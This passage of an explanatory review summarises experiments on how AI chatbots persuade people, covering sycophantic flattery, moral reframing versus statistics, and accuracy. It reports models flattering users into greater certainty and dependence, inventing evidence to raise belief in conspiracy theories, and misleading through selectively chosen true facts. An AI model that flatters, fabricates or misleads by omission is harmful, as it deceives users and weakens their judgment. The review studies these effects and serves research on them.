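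Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some read about a dispute along with a flattering or a critical reply from an AI. Others chatted live with an AI, and the 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gives the results for this group. Each figure is the difference that a flattering AI made, in points on the rating scale:

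| Rating | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| Likelihood of repairing the relationship | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.30 | 0.14 to 0.47 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.31 | 0.12 to 0.51 |

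A single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer of themselves and less inclined to make amends. It also made them think better of the AI and want to return to it. Flattery clearly affected a judgment with consequences for someone else, but it moved people in the direction they already leaned.

The pattern is similar for political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics, including gun control and abortion. The researchers recorded how strongly people held their view and how certain they were, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot. People whose chatbot validated their views became more extreme and more certain, and rated themselves higher on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People enjoyed disagreeable chatbots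 less and were less keen to use them again, and their views didn't become more moderate. The preprint hadn't been peer reviewed when PsyPost described it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

This effect may not show up in the usual measure of persuasion, the change in average attitude. Suppose one person starts at 30 on the scale and another at 70, and a flattering conversation moves them to 22 and 78. Their average is still 50, so the measured persuasive effect is zero, although both have moved 8 points. Researchers can detect the change only by measuring each person's distance from the midpoint, which here rises from 20 to 28. That increase might matter a great deal to a campaign trying to energize its supporters, but it wouldn't help one trying to win over opponents.

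Flattery may also persuade partly because people mistake it for evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that would probably say "yes" whether someone asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Suppose someone is 60 percent sure of a hunch and assumes that a chatbot agrees with 80 percent of true ideas and 40 percent of false ones. Its agreement should then double the odds that the hunch is true, from 1.5 to 3, which makes the person 75 percent sure. Two more rounds of agreement would make them 92 percent sure if they counted each as fresh evidence. But if the chatbot really agrees with 90 percent of ideas whether they are true or false, its agreement is not evidence, and the person should still be 60 percent sure.

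United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model in which even a perfectly rational user can slide into what the modellers call "delusional spiraling". The chatbot endorses a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot endorses that too. The user only has to misjudge how often the chatbot disagrees, and doesn't have to be vain.

A persuader could open with flattery, praising the nurse's objection as unusually perceptive before arguing against it. The experiments on sycophancy don't test this, because their flattering chatbots took the user's side throughout. The closest hint comes from the Covid-19 study, where replies without compliments were associated with a larger effect.

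### Someone the user talks to every day

Nearly all these experiments involve a single session between strangers. Rapport between people usually takes longer than 14 minutes to build, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) caution that the AI's lead over unfamiliar humans may not extend to a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts. Trust built over time could also make an AI more persuasive. If the nurse has used one assistant for a year to plan her shifts and check her mother's prescriptions, and it has usually been right, she has good reason to trust it on those tasks. She may also trust its opinion of the driving charge, even though its record on those tasks gives her no good reason to.

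Some researchers have followed people through several weeks of conversations with a sycophantic AI. The AI kept making them feel good in the moment, but they didn't become more intellectually humble or feel closer to the people around them, as they might have with support from other people. They also grew less satisfied with their social lives. These findings about wellbeing suggest that the pleasure of validation doesn't wear off quickly, but not that a familiar AI could persuade its users to change their opinions.

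More obviously, people come back to an assistant they like. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that most AI studies measure only acceptance because participants are paid to read the messages. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning, but they thought it would be much harder to reach large numbers of voters with a chatbot. An assistant that people already open every day doesn't have that problem. Flattery could increase its influence by keeping people coming back, without making any one argument more convincing.

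How much repetition adds is unknown. A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that a monthly conversation always has the same effect, say 10 pp, and that 40 percent of whatever has built up survives until the next one. The total just after each conversation then climbs towards

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 pp,

and falls back to about 6.7 pp before the next. In practice the later conversations would probably do less, because the AI would run out of new arguments and the user would have less room to move. A user might also grow suspicious of an assistant that brought up the same policy every month. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things that researchers still need to test.

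## Moral reframing, stories and emotional appeals compared with statistics

Rapport and flattery are ways of treating a person. Moral reframing, stories and emotional appeals are ways of making a case, so they compete more directly with statistics. Suppose a government wants to ban smoking in bars, and the target is a bar owner who thinks the state should leave businesses alone. An AI could argue for the ban in any of these ways (the people and figures are invented):

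| Approach | What the AI might write | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | In twelve cities with a ban, heart attacks fell by 8 percent and bars kept their takings. | It shows how common the benefits are and answers a worry about money. |
| One person's story | Maria served drinks for twenty years and never smoked. Now she can't climb the stairs to her flat. | People absorbed in a story argue back less and may see the issue through Maria's eyes. |
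| Emotional appeal | Your youngest barmaid will breathe poison tonight because you allow it. | Guilt or fear makes the issue feel urgent. |
| The target's own values | A worker should be free to earn a living without breathing a stranger's smoke. | The owner can support the ban without giving up his belief in freedom. |

These approaches overlap. Maria's story is also an emotional appeal, and a statistic about heart attacks can frighten people. Telling an AI to use stories in an experiment therefore probably also changes how much emotion and how many facts it uses. Few details in a story about a private person can be checked, so the messages of an AI that relies on stories will tend to have low information density.

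They also give the owner different information. The 8 percent figure measures how much difference a ban makes. Maria's story shows him what the harm is like, but her case could be very rare. The argument from freedom gives no information about what the ban would do, and it only helps if his objection is really one of principle and not mainly a fear of losing customers.

### Messages written by people

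Researchers compared statistics with stories about individual cases long before chatbots could write them. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled such experiments in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, found that statistics were more persuasive overall, but that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the issue involved a severe threat or their own health.

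Both results suggest that the standard AI experiment should favour statistics. It measures attitudes, and participants are assigned a policy that may have little to do with their lives. Even if facts do best there, a story might work better for someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis.

Freling and colleagues' finding fits poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people examine arguments more closely when an issue affects them. In the Missouri experiment on compulsory exams, the weak arguments relied on anecdotes, and students who might have to take the exam were not easily persuaded by them. But an exam is an inconvenience, while a serious illness is frightening, and frightened people may find it harder to think about rates and probabilities. If that is the explanation, fear, rather than personal relevance, gives stories their advantage.

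### Moral values and the person's own reasons

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared eight instructions for an AI trying to persuade people. Telling it to use moral reframing made it significantly less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. This is the most direct large-scale test of moral reframing by AI.

Argyle and colleagues tested a related idea, that people are more easily persuaded by reasons they already hold. They used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique in which the interviewer's questions bring out conflicts among a person's own beliefs and experiences. GPT-4 interviewed some participants this way over six turns, with instructions not to introduce new arguments. It made direct arguments to other participants in six-turn conversations, while others read a generic or microtargeted message. Control groups read or chatted about board games.

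One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about how far schools should limit teachers' political views in class. The AI argued against each participant's starting position unless they started out neutral. The persuasive effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. Argyle and colleagues had expected the motivational interview to do best, but it was often the weakest, and its effect on attitudes to immigration was not statistically significant. The experiments could detect differences of about 2 points, so they would probably have detected a large advantage for the interview.

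The interview did slightly better on another outcome, respect for opponents. In the education experiment, both kinds of conversation made people more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect, while the single messages had no significant effect. Argyle and colleagues suggest this happened because tolerance was one of the AI's main arguments on that topic. On immigration, people moved closer to their opponents' position without respecting them any more.

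### Drier writing and angrier writing

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared AI with human writers and not one tactic with another. In three experiments in late 2022, 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy before and after reading a message. The AI messages came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Other participants read a message by an ordinary person or an AI message that someone had picked from a set of five. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The effects, in points on a 101-point scale, were:

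| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| One of four policies, such as a carbon tax | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

Nearly everyone thought a human had written the AI's messages. They rated the messages as coming from someone better informed and more logical than the human writers (by about 3.5 points each), less angry (by 7.3 points) and less inclined to tell stories (by 9.4 points).

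The drier AI messages and the angrier, more story-like human ones were about equally persuasive. The difference between AI and human messages was 0.26 points on smoking (95 percent interval −1.60 to 2.12) and −0.52 points on assault weapons (−1.74 to 0.70). Both made the policies seem more compassionate, by 4.7 points for AI and 4.6 for humans, so a message doesn't need much anger or many stories to have that effect. But the AI and human writers differed in many ways at once. People's stories might have made up for weaker facts, or neither stories nor facts might have mattered.

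In an exploratory analysis of Bai and colleagues' first two experiments, the AI messages had an effect about 5.2 points smaller on strong Republicans than on strong Democrats. The average effect was about 2.5 points, so if the sample was evenly balanced, strong Democrats moved by roughly 5 points and strong Republicans by almost nothing. The gap for human messages was 3.9 points. Moral reframing is supposed to close gaps like this, but people rarely think of it when they write for the other side. Bai and colleagues didn't test an AI that used it.

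### Matching the reader's outlook

Simchon and colleagues tested whether AI can reword a political message to suit the reader's openness to experience, a personality trait that separates people who seek out novelty from those who prefer the familiar. They first asked people to rate how persuasive ten real Facebook advertisements were. The further an advertisement's style was from the reader's own openness, the less persuasive the reader found it. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it.

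| Advertisements | Participants | Difference between the two versions (*d*) | Effect of a mismatch on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, first study | 440 | not applicable | −0.07 |
| Real, repeated | about 800 | not applicable | −0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | 0.51 | −0.03 |

The third column comes from a separate language model that scored how much each rewritten advertisement would appeal to open people. A *d* of 0.07 means the two versions hardly differed. If the differences follow a normal curve, the version for open people would score higher than the other version in about 53 pairs out of 100. For ChatGPT, the figure would be about 70. GPT-3's versions had no statistically significant effect (P = 0.057), while ChatGPT's did.

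Simchon and colleagues estimate that the typical gain from matching would make 2,490 more people in every 100,000 rate a message as persuasive, which doesn't mean that as many would change their opinions. They defend their measure with a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size means the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. The experiments also had no control group that read nothing political and, like the iPhone experiment, no strong general advertisement for comparison.

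Openness is a personality trait rather than a moral value, but Simchon and colleagues also cite work by Matz and colleagues in which AI tailored political texts to moral values, for example by appealing to fairness or loyalty in a message about climate action.

### Heightened language in decisions with a right answer

Researchers can easily check whether emotional language has misled someone when the question has a right answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 such decisions each. Half predicted whether a school student would pass a class, and half whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three of the four groups also read the AI's explanation, in neutral, persuasive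 or propagandistic language. "Narrative" in the title means an explanation in prose, not a story in the usual sense.

One propagandistic explanation described an executive as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Compared with seeing only the prediction, none of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right (P = 0.44). The neutral explanation made people follow the AI's prediction significantly more often, and the persuasive one had a similar effect that fell just short of significance (P < 0.09). Propaganda seemed to help less than either, and it slowed people down. The extra reliance on the AI came largely from cases where it was wrong.

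Plain reasons were enough to make people trust the AI more, and grander language seemed to add nothing. But participants were judging strangers, had the facts in front of them, and learned the right answer after each decision. Freling and colleagues would expect emotion to have little effect under these conditions.

Marusich and colleagues also say that logical messages appear to persuade people better than emotional ones, citing Simchon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues. Neither study compared logical and emotional messages in its main experiments. Simchon and colleagues varied how well a message fitted the reader's openness, and Bai and colleagues varied who wrote it. The closest support is that participants in Bai's study who rated the AI's messages as more factual, logical and calm tended to be more persuaded by them. But they gave those ratings after reading the messages, so the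 ratings are weak evidence of what persuaded them.

### What models do when nobody asks them to persuade

Models might also be better at some tactics than others because they use some far more often in their normal writing. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, examined 6,000 simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. The conversations started from Reddit questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. In half of them, the five models being studied were not instructed to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

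The models used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 percent of the AI replies, compared with 22.6 percent of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. Framing, or presenting something from a particular angle, appeared in 34.3 percent of the AI replies and about 5 percent of the human ones. The human replies more often appealed to negative emotions, by 10.3 percentage points, and to a non-expert's experience, by 7.8 points.

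The figure of nearly 100 percent mostly reflects how broad the labels are, since almost any reply that gives a reason counts as a logical appeal. Two human annotators agreed well on common techniques but only moderately when each technique was weighted equally, so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable. The AI replies may also have contained more techniques because they were longer. Because the users were simulated, the audit can't show whether these techniques changed anyone's mind.

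Models adjusted to the topic more than to the user's manner. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 percentage points more often than average, and Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals 11.1 points more often. But when Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent and framing rose by 18.4 points, while encouragement to reflect almost disappeared.

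This affects how to read the 2025 comparison of instructions, because a model told only to persuade probably relies on logical appeals anyway. Telling it to use facts reinforces that tendency, while telling it to use a story or a moral appeal moves it away from its usual approach.

### Whether poor execution explains the weak results

A defender of moral reframing could say that the AI did it badly. The model was instructed to appeal to the participant's core moral values, but in many conversations its only information about the participant was what they typed. With so little information, a model may rely on a stereotype. The storytelling instruction called for personal experiences, which an AI doesn't have, and people who know they are talking to a machine may not believe an invented one.

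The experiments checked execution in different ways:

| Study | What varied | Compared with | Check of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | The persuasion strategy | A bare instruction to persuade | Count of claims under each instruction |
| Argyle and colleagues | Type of message or conversation | Text or chat about board games | Software comparison of the AI's texts and arguments |
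| Bai and colleagues | Who wrote the message | A neutral message | Readers' ratings of the author |
| Simchon and colleagues | Fit with the reader's openness | A poorer fit | Scores from a language model and human ratings of a sample |
| Marusich and colleagues | Style of explanation | The prediction alone | Software measures of length, readability, emotion and persuasive language |

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the AI's claims and confirmed that it used more facts when told to. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. In the main text, they report no comparable check on whether the stories were moving or whether the moral appeals matched anyone's values.

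Argyle and colleagues checked whether their conditions differed in style but not in substance. Software converted each text into numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the texts with similar ones close together. Texts from the same condition clustered, while one-sentence summaries of their arguments overlapped across conditions. In the motivational interviews, however, the AI's text looked much the same whether it was pushing people to the left or to the right. Its instructions called for this, but it may also mean that the AI was barely pushing at all.

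Simchon and colleagues' results support the objection most clearly, since GPT-3 barely changed the advertisements and had little effect, while ChatGPT changed them more and had a larger effect. Even ChatGPT's effect was less than half that of real advertisements. But the comparison isn't clean, because ChatGPT was also told not to oversell, and the researchers showed participants only the ten pairs from each model that differed most.

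Two studies suggest how much better execution could add. In Bai and colleagues' first two experiments, having a person pick one of five AI messages added about 0.9 points to the effect (−0.01 to 1.88). When Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, the gain was 2.3 pp with open-source models but only 0.6 pp with commercial ones. The instruction to use facts beat the bare instruction by 2.3 pp, and moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction, so the gap between facts and moral reframing was more than 2.3 pp. For commercial models, picking better drafts would probably close only part of that gap, even if it helped only moral reframing. But neither study tested what a much better storyteller would achieve, since both only picked among a model's own drafts.

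A better test would start from a message that already works, such as the article that presented same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Researchers could give one group of conservatives that article, another an AI's attempt at the same appeal, and a third a factual message. If the human article was more persuasive than the AI's attempt, the problem would be how the AI carried out the tactic, but if the factual message was more persuasive than both, the problem would be the tactic itself.

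Newer models may also do better. Marusich and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same instructions, and software analysis showed much the same pattern of differences between the neutral, persuasive and propagandistic versions. They therefore don't expect newer models to change their results much. But writing in a more heated style is easy, and models that have improved little at it could still have become better at working out what a bar owner cares about.

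## Whether the evidence has to be true

Telling an AI to argue from facts makes it more persuasive but doesn't ensure that its claims are true. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an automated fact-check rated 81 percent of the AI's claims as accurate, but the share was lower in many of the conditions that changed people's minds most. A campaign could therefore make its chatbot less accurate by making it more persuasive, even without asking it to lie.

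### More claims, less accuracy

The instruction asked for high-quality facts and evidence, and plenty of them. The most persuasive models responded by making many more claims, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
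| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made about 25 claims per conversation with the instruction and 10 without it, of which about 15.5 and 7.8 were accurate. So only about half of the 15 extra claims were accurate, compared with about 78% of the claims it made without the instruction. A model may use the facts it knows best first and then start guessing, though nobody has tested this. Participants still heard about twice as many accurate claims with the instruction.

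Other ways of making an AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues had open-source models send whichever draft reply looked most persuasive, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

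Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always trade off against each other. Among open-source models with the same post-training (the further training a model gets after it has learned from general text), the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasiveness.

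Accuracy can also depend on which side the AI takes. Researchers instructed chatbots to stay truthful and tested them on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those for right-leaning candidates were substantially less so. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, told Scientific American that the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump was particularly inaccurate. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who discuss the result in the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, attribute the gap to "imbalances in what the models 'know'" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025), which an instruction can't correct.

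### Whether the false claims do any of the persuading

Accuracy can fall as persuasiveness rises even if falsehoods aren't more persuasive. An AI that makes more claims may persuade better because of their number, and make more mistakes because it has run out of facts it can state reliably. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* that neither the voter study nor the 2025 study claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

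Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one open-source model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Compared with the standard instruction to use facts, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher and its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, though the difference in persuasion could easily be chance (P = 0.157). The P-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −1.7 to 0.3 points, so telling the model to fabricate probably gave it at most a very small advantage.

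This is a weak test, because the model fabricated hardly any more than before. Even in a conversation with 20 claims, an extra 2.51 percent is only about half a claim. The researchers also compared average results across all the conditions in each study. After they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate claims had no significant positive association with persuasion.

False claims can still help a persuader. Suppose two AIs each make 20 claims, and 2 of the first AI's claims are false, compared with 8 of the second's. If true and false claims persuade equally well, the two AIs will be equally persuasive, so comparing them will show no benefit from falsehood. But without its 8 false claims, the second AI would have only 12 claims left and would persuade less. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues fit this account. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about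 equally associated with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims alone (R² of 0.89, compared with 0.75).

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, goes further, telling Science Media Centre Spain that people are persuaded "not by the quality of arguments, but by their quantity". The experiments don't establish this, because they didn't vary the quality of claims separately from their number. A false claim can also be a strong argument if the listener believes it. For example, an invented hospital report about children with asthma may be a stronger argument for the driving charge than a true figure about bus times.

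If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, lying helps a persuader mainly when there aren't enough good true claims. That shortage should be rare on a question like the pension age, where there is true evidence on both sides, and much more of a problem for someone defending a false theory.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and doubting it. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. The participants could send up to ten messages before rating their belief again. A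 model with web search rated 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

Costello and colleagues chose uncertain people because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many ways, so it would be hard to compare how easily an AI moved each group. The results therefore don't show whether an AI could convert someone who already rejects a theory.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. Both were allowed to invent evidence. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced that permission with a truth constraint, telling the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

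| Experiment | Participants | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| 2. Ordinary version | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| 3. Truth constraint | 818 | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

These figures are point changes from before to after the conversation, because the experiments had no neutral control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because belief had hardly changed in earlier control groups. A drift of a point or so in either direction wouldn't affect the main results. The false claims in the last column are those that scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy, a stricter cut-off than the 50 used in the 2025 study.

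In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it lowered it. The ordinary version of the AI tried to persuade people of the theory in 97 percent of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after a conversation full of fabricated evidence.

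The averages don't show that large changes were more common in one direction. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a lot. Part of the gap may come from the scale, though, because the average starting belief was 55, and a belief can rise by 40 points only if it starts at 60 or below but can fall by that much from 40 or above.

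### What the truth constraint changed

The truth constraint cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by more than half but had little effect on its ability to argue against them. An AI rarely needs to invent anything to argue against a false theory, and the ordinary version's claims against conspiracy theories were already mostly accurate.

Two things weakened the case for the theories. In 14.8 percent of those conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory at all. It often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2 percent, the AI did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64 percent of the ordinary version's, or about 7.6 points. Together these figures give

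0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the measured 4.55. The constraint reduced the effect by about 7 points in total. Roughly 4 of these came from weaker arguments and 3 from the AI changing sides. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the changes of side, but this calculation suggests that the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

The AI probably changed sides most often on theories with little true evidence behind them, which would leave theories that were easier to argue for. The researchers therefore also compared only conversations in which the AI would have argued either side if asked. In these conversations, the case for the theories was still 3.09 points less effective than the case against them (95 percent interval 0.06 to 6.12).

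The number of claims can't easily explain why the arguments were weaker. Conversations averaged 12.6 specific, checkable claims relevant to the theory in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third. These averages include both sides of the argument, so the number of claims supporting the theories may have fallen further. Still, the similar averages suggest that true claims for a false theory are less persuasive than invented ones. An AI that can invent evidence can supply a leaked memo that would prove the theory, while a truthful one can offer only coincidences and unanswered questions.

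Because Costello and colleagues ran the second and third experiments separately, they didn't randomly assign people to the truth constraint. Participants in the third were also about eleven years younger on average. Age is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers found no reliable link between age and susceptibility across the four experiments. They didn't preregister the third experiment separately, and they describe all its analyses as exploratory.

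### Newer models and the willingness to lie

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The models kept their normal safeguards and had permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims |
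|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6 percent. Its safeguards worked much like the truth constraint in the third experiment, although nobody told it to be truthful. An AI company can evidently build a capable model that mostly declines to promote conspiracy theories, but safeguards don't always achieve this, as the other three models show.

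Among the models that followed instructions, those that made fewer false claims raised belief more. Three models are too few to show a pattern, especially since they differ in many other ways, but these results give no reason to think that making more false claims makes an AI more persuasive.

All three raised belief by more than the ordinary GPT-4o had in the second experiment. But the four models in the fourth experiment averaged about 2,580 words per conversation, compared with about 1,250 for the ordinary GPT-4o, so the larger effects may be partly due to the extra text.

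### True claims, false conclusions

Even under the truth constraint, the AI raised belief in theories that were almost all false. It may have done so by selecting accurate claims that supported them. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the claims made in favour of the theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.12 in the third.

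In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), Rand says that arguments built on accurate claims can "still mislead by omission". For example, a driving charge might have cut traffic in only four of the ten cities that introduced one. If an AI tells the nurse only about those four, every claim can pass a fact-check, but if she takes them as typical, she will conclude that charges nearly always work. True claims can also mislead when placed side by side. An AI might mention that an official resigned the day after a fire, and leave the listener to connect the two.

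*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how someone can influence a decision by choosing what information to reveal. In this theory, a listener can be swayed even when they know the speaker's motives and know that the speaker is being selective. Revealing some of the information often works better for the speaker than revealing all or none of it.

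Suppose the nurse will support a charge only if it is at least 50 percent likely to cut traffic, and she knows that 30 out of 100 planned charges will do so. A campaign group must publish a study of each one and report the result honestly. If the studies were perfectly accurate, she would support 30 charges. But the group chooses a lenient study design that approves all 30 charges that will work and 30 of the 70 that won't. Although she knows how lenient the design is, an approved charge still has a 30 in 60, or 50 percent, chance of working, so she supports 60 charges without having been lied to.

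This theory shows that selective truth can persuade, but not that it explains the results under the truth constraint. About 6 percent of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were still false, and a single false claim might account for much of the persuasion. Some people might also have raised their rating just because a knowledgeable speaker took their theory seriously. Costello and colleagues base their explanation on analyses they did after seeing the data. An experiment could test it by giving two groups the same true claims and adding the missing context for only one.

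When models are free to lie, they don't seem to rely only on selected true facts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI and human persuaders argued for right or wrong answers to questions about science, probability and logic. The AI made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which it defended a wrong answer, and misleading ones in 68 percent. Across all 3,563 conversations, only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. But these questions have a single right answer, so it may be hard to defend a wrong one without saying something false. Debates about a policy or a conspiracy theory leave much more room to persuade by choosing which true facts to present.

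The human raters in that study also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations. Misleading people with selected facts could therefore be harder to police than lying, for both human and AI monitors.

### Whether listeners notice

Participants in the experiments on political attitudes were very bad at noticing inaccuracy. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

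Most people don't know the figures on assisted dying or the cost of the monarchy, and they had little chance to look them up while chatting. Someone the AI had just convinced may also have been reluctant to say its claims were false. The correlation doesn't show how well people would judge accuracy if they had a reason to check.

Evidence is mixed on whether people like an AI more when it misleads them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants said the AI that promoted the theory gave them more new information than the AI that argued against it (6.15 compared with 5.14 on a ten-point scale). They also rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and rated the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation, compared with 0.37 after the other. The second experiment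 had similar results, although the difference in trust was only marginally significant.

The result reversed when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only the conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side. People rated the AI that argued against the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of the four qualities, and trusted AI slightly more after talking to it. The reversal presumably comes from the later experiments, which used the truth constraint and the newer models. The researchers stress the earlier result in their discussion, but the pooled result is a reason to doubt that misleading people generally makes an AI more popular.

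People may sense that an argument is bad without becoming warier of the AI that made it. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants discussed five questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI defended the right answer every time for some participants and the wrong answer every time for others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was very confident about. Half of the participants were told the right answer after each conversation.

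| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answers | 67% persuaded in the fifth conversation | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers became much more sceptical of the AI that had been wrong, but they also trusted the reliable AI enough to follow it two times out of three when it made a mistake. Among people who didn't learn the answers, the AI's record made no significant difference. Yet when they disagreed with the AI in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. They seem to have judged the individual arguments fairly well without drawing conclusions about the AI's reliability.

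Across all their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that an AI defending the truth was somewhat more successful than one defending a falsehood (81 percent compared with 71 percent). The advantage was concentrated among people who were already confident in their answer. Some of it may also have arisen because the AI abandoned its position in 8 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which it had to defend a right one. Without the conversations in which it gave up, the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance.

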